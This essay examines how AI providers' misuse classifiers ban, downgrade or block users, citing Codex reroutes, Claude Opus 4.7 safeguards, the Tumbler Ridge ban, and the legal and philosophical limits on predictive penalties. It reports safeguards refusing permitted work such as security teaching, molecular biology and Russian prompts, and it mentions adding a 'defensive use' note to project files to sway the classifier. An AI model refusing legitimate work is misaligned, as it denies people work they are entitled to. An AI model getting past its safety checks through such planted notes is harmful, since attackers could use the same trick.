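One verifiable complaint may prove that a system makes a certain kind of mistake, but even hundreds can't show how often it does, because people who have no trouble rarely post about it and many who do have trouble never find out why. Most complaints about AI misuse detectors are also unverified.

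In February 2026, some Codex users discovered that a weaker model was answering them. They had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's most capable coding model at the time. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user posted a log from February 12 showing a reply from GPT-5.2 and complained of not being told about the switch. If genuine, the log is good evidence of which model replied, but it doesn't show why the switch happened.

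In a message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI told users that they could regain access to the model by verifying themselves. It also said it planned to notify users when it rerouted them, so the notices Vaughan describes in his guide to Codex apparently came later. In a Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. This account is second-hand, and the number of users affected is unknown.

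A silent downgrade is particularly hard to contest because, unlike a ban, it may go unnoticed. A user who gets a weaker model may just think the usual one is performing badly that day. A table of bans and appeals wouldn't include these users.

Complaints continued after OpenAI fixed the apparent bug. Vaughan links to April 2026 reports from people who say Codex flagged them while they were reorganizing an ordinary user interface or preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. OpenAI's collaborators told one of them that the report would help tune the classifier, but did not admit a mistake.

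Vaughan concludes that false positives are common enough to disrupt everyday programming, but a few dozen reports can't establish that without the number of people using Codex. He also suggests adding a note to a project's files explaining that its security code is for defense, but if this works, it would also work for attackers.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 drew similar complaints that month. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarizes a report in The Register, mentions more than 30 in April. Users reported that the safeguards blocked cybersecurity teaching material, computational work on the structure of biological molecules, and prompts in Russian. Some said that exemptions Anthropic had already approved did not work when they used the model through the API.

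These complaints concern blocked requests, not lost accounts. But if Anthropic counts blocks as violations, a teacher who prepares a security class every week could end up under its stricter filters.

In one of the better-supported cases, Helton, a security professional, describes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused a request that appeared to violate the usage policy. The error message contained a link to apply for Anthropic's verification program and a suggestion to use an older model in the meantime. A few days after he applied, Anthropic approved him for "Dual-use cybersecurity activities".

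The approval doesn't prove that the blocked request was harmless, but it shows that Anthropic was willing to trust him with this kind of work once it knew more about him. Approval may not prevent further mistakes, because Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* warns that its classifiers may still block permitted security work in every tier. The company confirms that these mistakes happen but doesn't say how often.

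The recruiter who reported losing a ChatGPT account over candidates' résumés never got a public answer. An OpenAI representative moved the matter to a private support ticket and closed the thread, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. That protects the user's privacy, but it also keeps others from learning whether OpenAI reversed the ban or had a good reason for it. Most public complaints likewise don't show how the case ended.

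### Russian passports

In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described complaints from people who lost their accounts after completing Anthropic's identity check with Russian documents. Tech Times' *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) added that one of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand.

Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason, and the complaints are unverified. The users may have had something else in common, such as how they paid or where they had logged in before. A legal obligation could also explain some of the bans.

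But if nationality was the reason, appeal figures would not reveal the problem. A reviewer who checked only whether the passport was Russian would overturn none of these bans. At best, overturn rates measure how often a company breaks its own rules. A subscriber in New Zealand could reasonably object to the rule itself, since it would treat her as a risk, or at least as unwelcome, because of her nationality, which has nothing to do with what she asked Claude.

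### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI correctly banned one user who later killed eight people. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that on February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then shot five students and an educational assistant at a school before killing herself.

OpenAI's misuse detection flagged the ChatGPT account of the suspect in a Canadian school shooting, and the company banned it eight months before the attack, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Her conversations had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI considered alerting the police but decided against it. Its threshold for doing so was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's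 *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026), and OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning.

After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic. As far as anyone can tell, the ban prevented none of the harm. Yet in a table like Anthropic's, it would count as a ban that OpenAI never had to reverse.

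OpenAI was right that she had broken its rules, which was easier to judge than what she would do. It may also have been right that no attack was imminent in June 2025, since the shooting came eight months later, but imminence was the wrong thing to predict if the aim was to prevent the shooting.

OpenAI has since changed its position, and an executive says in *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* that the company would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. Families and witnesses have filed 37 lawsuits, and British Columbia filed its own in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled them. No court has ruled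 on that allegation.

Whether OpenAI should act on weaker evidence depends partly on how many other users had similar conversations and never hurt anyone, which the company hasn't published. Suppose there were 2,000 such accounts and one of the users would go on to commit a mass shooting. If OpenAI referred them all to the police, officers would contact 1,999 people who were never going to attack anyone. If police contact prevented half of the harm, the referrals would be worth it as long as a mass shooting is more than about 4,000 times as bad as one needless police visit.

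It probably is, at least if most visits are brief and polite. Some won't be, and a person who used ChatGPT to write a violent novel might have good reason to fear armed officers at the door. A trained reviewer could reduce needless visits by first screening out novelists and other obvious mistakes.

The same calculation favors a ban much less if users can return with a new account, as Van Rootselaar did. A ban might then prevent 1 percent of the harm instead of half, and the shooting would have to be about 200,000 times as bad as wrongly banning one person to justify a ban. Eight deaths might still be that bad, but a ban would be a very unreliable way to prevent them. It could also make the user harder to watch if the company doesn't connect the new account to the old one.

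## What courts and regulators require

Even if a ban would do more good than harm, the law might forbid it or attach conditions, such as a warning or an appeal. American courts have mostly let governments punish people more heavily because of what they might do next. The European Union gives people rights against companies, but many of those rights may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

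### Three strikes in the Supreme Court

In 2000 Gary Ewing stole three golf clubs worth $399 each while on parole. Because he already had convictions for a robbery and three burglaries, he received 25 years to life under California's three-strikes law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentence 5–4 in *Ewing v. California*.

The Eighth Amendment bans cruel and unusual punishments. In Ewing v. California, Justice O'Connor, writing for three of the five justices who upheld Ewing's sentence, accepted that this bars prison terms "grossly disproportionate" to the crime. But she weighed the sentence against his whole record, not just the theft, and held that California had a reasonable basis for believing that much longer sentences for repeat offenders would serve its aims. She left the legislature to decide whether the law was wise. Justices Scalia and Thomas upheld the sentence without testing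 whether it was proportionate to the crime. In dissent, Justice Breyer called the sentence virtually unique in its harshness for such an offense.

In *Ewing v. California*, Justice O'Connor cited a report that about 67 percent of people released from state prisons were charged with a serious new crime within three years. That figure covers released prisoners in general, so it is a poor guide to the risk posed by one man with Ewing's record. California didn't have to show that he was likely to offend again or that its law worked. The ruling sets a very low minimum, which a bad strikes rule can meet. California's voters later narrowed the state's strikes law through Proposition 36.

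The California Supreme Court had already softened the state's three-strikes law in *People v. Superior Court (Romero)* (1996). Jesus Romero faced at least 25 years for possessing 0.13 grams of cocaine, but the trial judge disregarded his earlier strikes and imposed six years. The Supreme Court rejected the prosecutors' argument that a judge could do this only at their request. Judges had long had the power to dismiss charges "in furtherance of justice", and the three-strikes law hadn't clearly taken it away. Giving prosecutors a veto would also have raised doubts about the separation of powers. A judge who disregards a strike must give reasons based on the defendant's background and crimes, not on a crowded court calendar or a dislike of the law.

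The judge in Ewing v. California had the power to disregard a prior strike and chose not to, so the power doesn't guarantee leniency. An AI company could still easily copy it by letting a reviewer disregard a strike and record the reason.

### When a court must consider the individual

In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made the death penalty automatic for first-degree murder. The plurality objected that the law treated offenders as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". They reasoned that death differs so much from any prison term that a court must consider the person's character and the circumstances of the crime before imposing it.

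Ronald Harmelin asked the Court to extend this rule to prison sentences. He had received mandatory life without parole for possessing 672 grams of cocaine, and he had no earlier felony convictions. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Court refused, again because death is different from other punishments. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), it made an exception for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. If a state can imprison an adult for life without considering his circumstances, the Constitution seems unlikely to require a hearing before someone loses a chatbot account.

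Even when the law requires individual consideration, the prediction can be weak. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a Texas jury had to decide whether Thomas Barefoot would be dangerous in future before it could sentence him to death. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would be. The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that long-term predictions of this kind were wrong about two times in three, which matches Monahan's estimate. The Court still allowed the testimony, observing that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and trusting cross-examination to expose the errors.

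### Risk scores in court

Police in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing an officer. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when imposing six years in prison. Loomis appealed on three grounds: the tool's developer kept its formula secret, a score built from group data denied him an individualized sentence, and the tool took his sex into account.

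In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the answers and records that went into his score. The score was only one factor, and the judge was free to disagree with it. Including sex made the tool more accurate, and Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex.

But the court also barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a score must include warnings that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, that some studies suggest COMPAS may be unfair to minority defendants, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

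I doubt that these warnings change much. A judge who learns that a score describes a group still has to decide how much weight to give it. Judges can nearly always find other reasons for a sentence, so it is hard to tell whether the score affected it. The warning about validation is more useful because the state can act on it.

The Supreme Court of Canada made validation a legal duty in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess his risk and psychology. Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous people, but it kept using them without checking whether they did. The court held, by seven votes to two, that the service had broken the law.

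The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because he hadn't proved that the tools gave wrong results for Indigenous prisoners. He didn't need to prove that under the statute, because the prison service had a duty to check. A similar rule would help AI users, who can't test a company's detector themselves. If people complained that the detector blocked harmless prompts in Russian, the company would have to find out whether they were right.

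### Suspensions under EU law

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has a rule for repeat violators that is almost the opposite of three strikes. Article 23 requires online platforms to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. The platform must decide case by case and consider at least:

- how many illegal items the person provided in a given period
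- what proportion of everything they provided was illegal
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
- what the person intended, if the platform can tell

Considering what proportion of a user's activity is misuse protects heavy users, and considering intent gives a reviewer a reason to read the conversation. The platform must also explain its policy in its terms, with examples of what it considers when deciding what counts as misuse and how long to suspend someone.

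But Article 23 covers only manifestly illegal content. A virologist's questions about viral proteins aren't illegal, even if an AI company's policy forbids them. When a company enforces its own terms, Article 14 requires it to act in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and to respect users' fundamental rights. An automatic ban after three flags might well fail that test, but Article 14, unlike Article 23, doesn't list factors to consider.

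The EU's Digital Services Act also gives suspended users procedural rights. Under Article 17, a company must tell them which facts it relied on, which rule it says they broke, whether it used automated tools, and how to contest the decision. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain for free, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. Users can then go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, though its decisions don't bind the platform.

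### Which AI services the EU law covers

The duties depend on what kind of service a company provides.

| Duty | Services it applies to |
|---|---|
| Enforce terms proportionately; report on moderation, including possible error rates | All intermediary services |
| Give reasons for a suspension; report suspected threats to life | Services that store users' content |
| Hear complaints; engage with outside dispute bodies; follow Article 23 | Online platforms, which also publish users' content |
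| Assess risks to society every year; give researchers access to data | Platforms and search engines designated as having at least 45 million monthly EU users |

The third row doesn't clearly cover private conversations with a chatbot. Under this law, publishing means making information available to a potentially unlimited number of people, and a question typed to Claude normally goes only to Claude. Someone who loses an account over private chats may therefore have no right under it to have qualified staff supervise how their complaint is handled.

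In the overview of its EU report, Anthropic doesn't list which parts of Claude.ai the law covers. Web search is presumably one of them, because Anthropic mentions that it and its search provider block illegal web addresses. It also mentions action against accounts, but a banned user in Paris couldn't tell from the overview whether she had a right to be given reasons or to complain. Anthropic also says its EU user numbers are well below 45 million, so the duties in the last row don't apply to it.

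OpenAI reports on more of its services. Its report for 2025 covers ChatGPT itself, ChatGPT's search function, its catalog of custom chatbots, its developer forum and the video tool Sora 1. But OpenAI says users can challenge only "certain moderation decisions" under the EU complaint rules.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation brings extra duties, which apply by January 2027. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that an average of about 185.6 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search features each month in the six months to September 2026, roughly four times the threshold for designation.

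In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) call ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because many conversations never search the web. They think it is still unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't by itself make it an online platform, so banned users don't automatically get the rights in the third row.

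It could help them indirectly. OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service poses to fundamental rights and how its moderation and enforcement affect those risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that approved researchers will be able to request data to study such risks. If the data includes a sample of banned accounts, outsiders might be able to estimate how many bans are wrong.

The duty to report threats to life could also matter for cases like Tumbler Ridge. A service that stores users' content must alert the authorities when it learns of information that raises a suspicion that a life-threatening crime "is likely to take place". The crime doesn't have to be imminent, whereas imminence was part of the test OpenAI used before the shooting. The law didn't apply in Canada and may not cover private chats, but it suggests that lawmakers would sometimes accept more false alarms than OpenAI did.

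### Decisions by machine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in general, including private chats. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result, and demand that a human intervene.

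A week of stricter filters probably isn't significant enough. A permanent ban might be, at least for a programmer whose income depends on the account, but the question is unsettled.

Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to a company that produces a score even if another company makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her, and SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency wouldn't have to give one and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

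This reasoning could apply to the Microsoft tool that customers use to score potentially abusive users from 0 to 1. If a customer suspends nearly everyone who scores above 0.9, the score is effectively the decision. Microsoft might reply that, unlike SCHUFA, it only processes data on the customer's instructions. If so, the duties would fall mainly on the customer.

A token human review isn't enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whom Uber had cut off for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic. An AI company whose reviewers approve every ban in a few seconds could have the same problem.

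The EU's AI Act forbids using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. This ban sounds as if it should cover account restrictions. According to the law's preamble, people should be judged on what they actually do. The ban doesn't apply to AI that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

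The EU ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile probably doesn't cover a company that screens its own users. Under the European Commission's nonbinding 2025 guidelines, the ban can cover private companies acting for the police or under a legal duty to assess the risk of crime, but not a business that profiles customers to protect its own interests when predicting crime is only incidental. Most misuse detectors also look at what a user typed, which is more than a profile, and much of what they look for isn't a crime. A company that restricted people solely because their age and country suggested future hacking would come much closer to what the law forbids.

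### Meta's strikes and the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, issued its first decision on a permanent ban in June 2026. That decision, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, examines strikes in more detail than any of these laws.

Meta's strikes expire after a year. A first strike usually brings only a warning. Meta restricts the account more with further strikes and disables it when they reach a threshold. Severe strikes have a separate threshold. Not every violation earns a strike, and for most kinds Meta gives none for posts more than 90 days old. Under what the Board calls the "one and done" approach, Meta can also disable an account for one egregious violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, however few strikes it has.

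The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The account was close to the strike threshold but hadn't reached it, so Meta banned it for the threats themselves. The Board agreed that the threats were credible and that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to protect her. It considered the earlier strikes relevant because they showed that the account holder hadn't responded to warnings, but it didn't treat them as decisive.

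The Board was much more critical of how Meta had handled the account. Nobody at the company reviewed the threats promptly, and the journalist had to complain through employees she knew. Because of the delay, the account holder also missed chances to learn what he had done wrong and change. Meta's published rules contradicted each other, with one page setting a 30-day restriction on creating content at five strikes and another at ten. Meta's reviewers had no clear framework for deciding when a safety risk justified a ban.

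Meta also had few penalties to choose from. It doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations and only blocks them from broadcasting live. It had blocked this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the man could still post pictures. The Oversight Board suggested a read-only period for people who break the rules in ordinary posts, and a significant but time-limited suspension for some egregious violations with mitigating factors. AI companies could use similar penalties, for example by letting a suspended user read and export old conversations.

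The Board also wants companies to publish their strike thresholds, let users appeal in writing, and prioritize human review in borderline cases. It doesn't consider an appeal effective if the same automated process only rechecks the same information. Meta can ban someone for a single egregious violation, which limits the risk that people will exploit a published threshold. An AI company could also publish its thresholds while keeping the power to ban someone for one egregious violation.

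The decision is weaker evidence about ordinary bans. Meta chose to refer this case, and it was easy to judge because the man had posted a target over a journalist's face. The Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from users who thought their own bans were wrong or didn't understand them, but it has no authority to hear their appeals. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles instead of formal recommendations, and those principles don't bind OpenAI or Anthropic.

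### What American users can rely on

If OpenAI bans someone in Ohio without explanation, she has few legal rights to challenge the ban. The U.S. Constitution's guarantee of due process restricts governments, not private companies. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that YouTube doesn't become part of the government by hosting public speech. So even if *Loomis* had banned risk scores altogether, an AI company could still have used them.

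A restricted user's main protection is her contract with the company, which the company wrote. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users of its reasons for acting against them. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices, which could include promising human review and never providing it, but a company can avoid that risk by not promising such review.

In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws requiring large social media companies to explain some of their moderation decisions. Neither law was written with chatbots in mind. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts without deciding whether states can require such explanations.

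California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect for businesses in January 2027, cover only finance, housing, education, employment and health care. The state's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to more kinds of business and bars them from discriminating by national origin or citizenship. A Russian living in California who lost an account because of her citizenship might have a claim under the Act, unless the company had a legal duty to exclude her. The Act probably wouldn't protect a virologist who lost her account because of her research.

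Companies offer more ways to appeal where governments require them. OpenAI lets users in the UK, Australia and Brazil submit additional appeals about actions that regulation covers.

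## Whether it is fair to judge people by class

An AI company could probably ban the virologist in Ohio with three flags legally, but the ban could still be unfair. Philosophers and criminologists have argued for decades about whether the state may hold people longer because of what others like them have done. Some of the objections to this practice apply almost unchanged to restricting an AI account, but others depend on features specific to punishment.

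### Punishment for a crime that hasn't happened

Desert is the idea that people should get what their conduct has earned. The objection to predictive sentencing mentioned earlier, from von Hirsch and Gottfredson, rests on it and has four steps:

1. Punishment condemns a person as well as making them suffer.
2. Nobody deserves condemnation for a choice they haven't made.
3. A crime that someone will probably commit is a choice they haven't made.
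4. So nobody deserves extra punishment for such a crime, even if the forecast is perfect.

The lawyers Miller and Morris (1987), in *Predictions of Dangerousness*, agree that a forecast can't justify more punishment than a crime deserves. But they don't think desert fixes an exact sentence, because we lack the "moral calipers" to measure one. If any sentence from two to three years would be fair for a certain kind of burglary, a judge could give the more dangerous of two burglars three years and the other burglar two years, and neither would get more than he deserved.

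The man with three years could still complain that his sentence is longer than the other burglar's. According to *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, unequal punishments are unjust because they treat one offender as more blameworthy than his conduct warrants. The two burglars did the same thing, but the longer sentence suggests that one did something worse. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson discuss a compromise that allows only small differences of this kind, but they point out that these can't prevent much crime.

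Some defenders of predictive sentencing reply that it mostly affects people who deserve more punishment anyway, since a long record suggests both greater blame and greater risk. Von Hirsch (1984), in *Ethics of Selective Incapacitation*, rejects this because, as explained earlier, judging blame and predicting risk require using a record in different ways.

### Whether losing an account is a punishment

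The desert objection applies to an account restriction only if the restriction is a punishment. Quarantine isn't a punishment, because officials who isolate a traveler with a dangerous infection don't blame her for having it. In Britain, a driver who gets twelve points on their license within three years is normally banned from driving for at least six months. The ban keeps a bad driver off the road, but it is also part of the penalty for offenses that the driver could have contested in court.

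A week of extra checks on an account is more like quarantine, and a ban for several confirmed violations more like losing a license. A permanent ban for "Cyber Abuse" based only on flags is harder to defend than either, because it amounts to an accusation nobody has established.

A company can't avoid the objection just by calling a ban a safety measure. Miller and Morris describe English laws that kept habitual criminals locked up after their sentences ended. Officials gave these men more comforts and recreation, on the theory that they were now being detained rather than punished, but the men might reasonably have cared more that they were still locked up.

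A preventive restriction should work differently from a punishment. It should end when the risk ends, and the company should limit the burden on the user, for instance by refunding an unused subscription.

However, treating a restriction as purely preventive also removes a protection. Desert limits punishment, because a minor offense deserves only a minor penalty. Quarantine can last as long as the infection, even if the patient is blameless. Slobogin proposes other limits for sentences based on risk. The state could intervene only after a crime or imminently risky conduct, its response would have to be proportionate to the risk, and officials would have to choose the least drastic measure that reduced that risk. Under the last rule, a company shouldn't ban someone if stricter filters would be enough.

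### Who should bear the risk

Floud and Young (1981), in *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice*, a report on dangerous offenders in England and Wales, approached the problem differently. They asked who should bear a risk that somebody has to bear. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If an offender who may do grave harm goes free, his potential victims bear the risk of that harm. If the state detains him, he bears the risk that his detention is unnecessary.
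2. The state can't remove both risks.
3. People normally have a right to be presumed harmless, but someone who has culpably caused or risked grave harm has put that right in question.
4. So the state may shift the risk onto him, if no less restrictive measure would work.

Miller and Morris use a similar argument to answer the complaint about false positives. After the Second World War, people in London kept finding unexploded bombs. Very few went off while workers were moving them, but nobody would call a bomb harmless just because it didn't explode. Miller and Morris argue that a person can likewise be dangerous now even if he never attacks anyone.

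The bomb comparison suits a man who would have attacked someone if he had met the wrong person on the wrong night, but not most users whom a misuse detector flags by mistake. If the recruiter's account of the résumés is accurate, the recruiter was never dangerous. Miller and Morris accept that some docile people will end up in a high-risk group through bad luck, though they expect most members to be fairly dangerous. That expectation is plausible for men with violent records, but not for a group in which 92 percent of the flags are wrong, as in the earlier example with 100 million users.

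Critics also attacked the third premise. Bottoms and Brownsword (1982), in *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report*, point out that the state quarantines people who have done nothing wrong. If it may shift a risk only onto someone at fault, quarantine should be forbidden too. Floud and Young had to limit their principle to sentencing to avoid this result. Bottoms and Brownsword prefer an approach based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of rights, where only a competing right can defeat an individual's right. They argue that the detained offender's right outweighs the public's because he is certain to lose his freedom, while the public only might lose its safety.

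Their argument is weaker for AI accounts, because a right to use a chatbot, if there is one, matters much less than a right not to be locked up. The certainty of a harm also can't be decisive by itself, since people who fasten a seat belt accept a small but certain inconvenience to avoid an unlikely death.

Even if the argument for shifting risk works, it covers few cases. *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (Floud, 1982) would allow protective sentences only to prevent grave harm, including death, serious injury and financial loss that causes severe hardship. The offender could contest the assessment, the court would have to give reasons, the case would go automatically to the Court of Appeal, and an independent tribunal would review the detention regularly.

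Floud and Young estimated that their scheme could have produced about 140 protective orders in 1978, a figure that Bottoms and Brownsword considered unsupported. Anthropic now bans millions of accounts a year. Most of those bans were presumably not meant to prevent grave harm, so the company would need a different justification for them, such as a user's breach of contract.

### What a flag forfeits

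Floud and Young hold that the state must establish someone's guilt before it can question whether he is harmless. Miller and Morris make a similar point with a sixteen-year-old who has dropped out of school, has no job and runs with a street gang. They suppose he has a one-in-twenty chance of taking part in a violent crime within six months. The state can't detain him for that risk. But if he commits a nonviolent crime such as shoplifting, a judge may consider the same risk when choosing his sentence, even if the shoplifting makes violence no more likely.

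For Miller and Morris, the shoplifting conviction matters even though the risk of violence hasn't changed, because it gives the state a reason to punish him at all. The forecast then affects only how severe the punishment is. An unreviewed flag shows only that a classifier reacted to something, so by this reasoning the user has forfeited nothing and the company has no comparable reason to act.

But some burdens are small enough to impose on people who have forfeited nothing. When President Reagan addressed the National Rifle Association in 1983, everyone in the audience had to walk through a metal detector. Miller and Morris guess that the chance of an assassination attempt was one in a hundred million, but they still consider the precaution reasonable because it burdened people so little and the possible harm was so grave. They would also let airport staff question a traveler who matched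 a hijacker's profile, and search him if there were further grounds.

A flag could similarly justify an extra check on a request but not a ban. A violation confirmed by a human reviewer is closer to a conviction, though the company is both accuser and judge. Miller and Morris would then allow a forecast to affect the penalty if reliable evidence showed that the person was much more dangerous than others with a similar offense and record.

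For example, suppose two users have each made one confirmed request for ransomware, and a fair penalty for this is a suspension of one to four weeks. In earlier cases that the company followed up, 40 percent of users like the first asked again, compared with 10 percent of users like the second. The company could suspend the first user for four weeks and the second for one, but it couldn't ban the first permanently, because that would exceed the fair penalty. It also couldn't justify the longer suspension by showing that the first user was riskier than the average customer, since that is probably true of nearly everyone with a confirmed violation.

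These limits don't help much if the company can change the range of penalties whenever it likes. An American article also called *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* describes a fear that courts will overuse predictions of danger once they are allowed to consider them. An AI company usually sets its own maximum penalty, while a judge has to sentence within a maximum set by the legislature.

### Whether statistics alone can justify blame

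Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a driver who breaks both legs swerving to avoid a taxi at night. She couldn't see its color, but six in ten of the taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. A civil claim normally only has to be more likely true than not, and 60 percent meets that standard. Yet most people would be uncomfortable making Red Cab pay.

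Her criminal example is more extreme. Tice and Simonson independently shoot at a man they both hate. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson five, and a single pellet kills him. Tice is 95 percent likely to be the killer, but convicting him of murder on that basis still seems wrong, even though he certainly attempted it. Thomson thinks that people who object have something like this in mind:

1. It is unjust to hold someone liable if it would be just luck that the verdict was true.
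2. To avoid this, a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did.
3. Red Cab's share of the taxis and Tice's share of the pellets have no such connection.
4. So those figures aren't enough.

A witness who saw a red taxi would provide the missing connection, because the taxi's color would explain why it looked red to her. Statistics can also provide it. If an employer's workforce is much whiter than the local population, a policy of discrimination could explain both that gap and why the employer rejected a particular Black applicant.

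The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that all evidence depends on generalizations. If a witness says she saw a red taxi, a court believes her because people who say that are usually right. Liu and Liang (2020) discuss a similar example, in which one person calls another "sweetie". This suggests that they are a couple only because couples are usually the ones who talk that way, even though it seems to be evidence about those two people in particular.

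Thomson answers that we can use statistics to judge how confident to be in a causal connection, but they can't replace that connection. This distinguishes the witness from the market share, but it doesn't explain why an innocent defendant should prefer an unreliable witness to a reliable statistic.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher give a better explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They imagine a thousand people at a stadium, only ten of whom bought tickets. John is one of the thousand, so he is 99 percent likely to be a gatecrasher. But if he had bought a ticket, the figures would have been almost the same, and a court relying on them would still have convicted him. A verdict is "sensitive" if the court would probably not have reached it had it been false, and this one is not. A video of John climbing the fence would make the verdict sensitive,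 because there would probably be no such video if he had paid.

Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should sacrifice accuracy for sensitivity as such. They ask which legal system you would choose for your children, one whose verdicts had better philosophical credentials or one that convicted fewer innocent people. Choosing the former, they write, would be "fetishism". Their reason for distrusting the stadium figures is that convicting on them gives John no reason to buy a ticket. If S is the penalty, p₁ the chance of punishment for someone who breaks the rule and p₀ the chance for someone who obeys, then:

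deterrent effect = S × (p₁ − p₀)

For John, p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1, so the threat of punishment has almost no effect, however severe the penalty.

A ban based on nationality has the same defect, because nothing a user types affects her chance of losing her account. A rule that counts confirmed violations is better. Enoch and colleagues suggest that although using someone's past against him weakens his reason to obey once he has a record, it strengthens his reason to avoid getting a record in the first place.

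The virologist's flag is sensitive to what she asked, since the classifier probably wouldn't have flagged her if she hadn't asked about viral proteins. It isn't sensitive to whether she intends harm, since she doesn't and the classifier flagged her anyway. A company needs only evidence of what she asked to block a forbidden request, but to ban her as a future attacker it needs evidence of her intentions, which another flag for the same work won't provide.

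Courts do base liability on purely statistical evidence in cases about harm from toxic substances, according to *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*. Krauss (2022) argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that such evidence can be enough even for a criminal conviction. If he is right, our discomfort about Red Cab may be a mistake.

Using group statistics to take precautions raises fewer doubts than using them to assign blame. Enoch and colleagues note that a deli's bad track record is a good reason to avoid its sandwiches, even without proof that today's sandwich is bad. A company could likewise use statistics to decide which requests to check, without accusing the people who sent them.

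### What treating someone as an individual requires

Some people object that judging people by group statistics ignores each person's claim to be treated as an individual. *Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of an ambitious young woman an employer passes over because women are more likely to leave a job to raise children. She has never considered doing so, and asks the employer not to judge her by her group.

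But Schauer would point out that the employer can't avoid generalizing. Even if he looks only at her degree and her last job, he is relying on how people with similar degrees and jobs have performed. For the objection to make sense, treating people as individuals has to mean something other than avoiding generalizations.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information you can reasonably get, including statistics. An employer who ignored the woman's stated plans would fail this test, but one who knew only her sex might not. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also accepts generalizations, but bases his account on respect for autonomy. On this account, whoever judges her should give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life, and shouldn't treat her future choices as already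 settled by her group membership.

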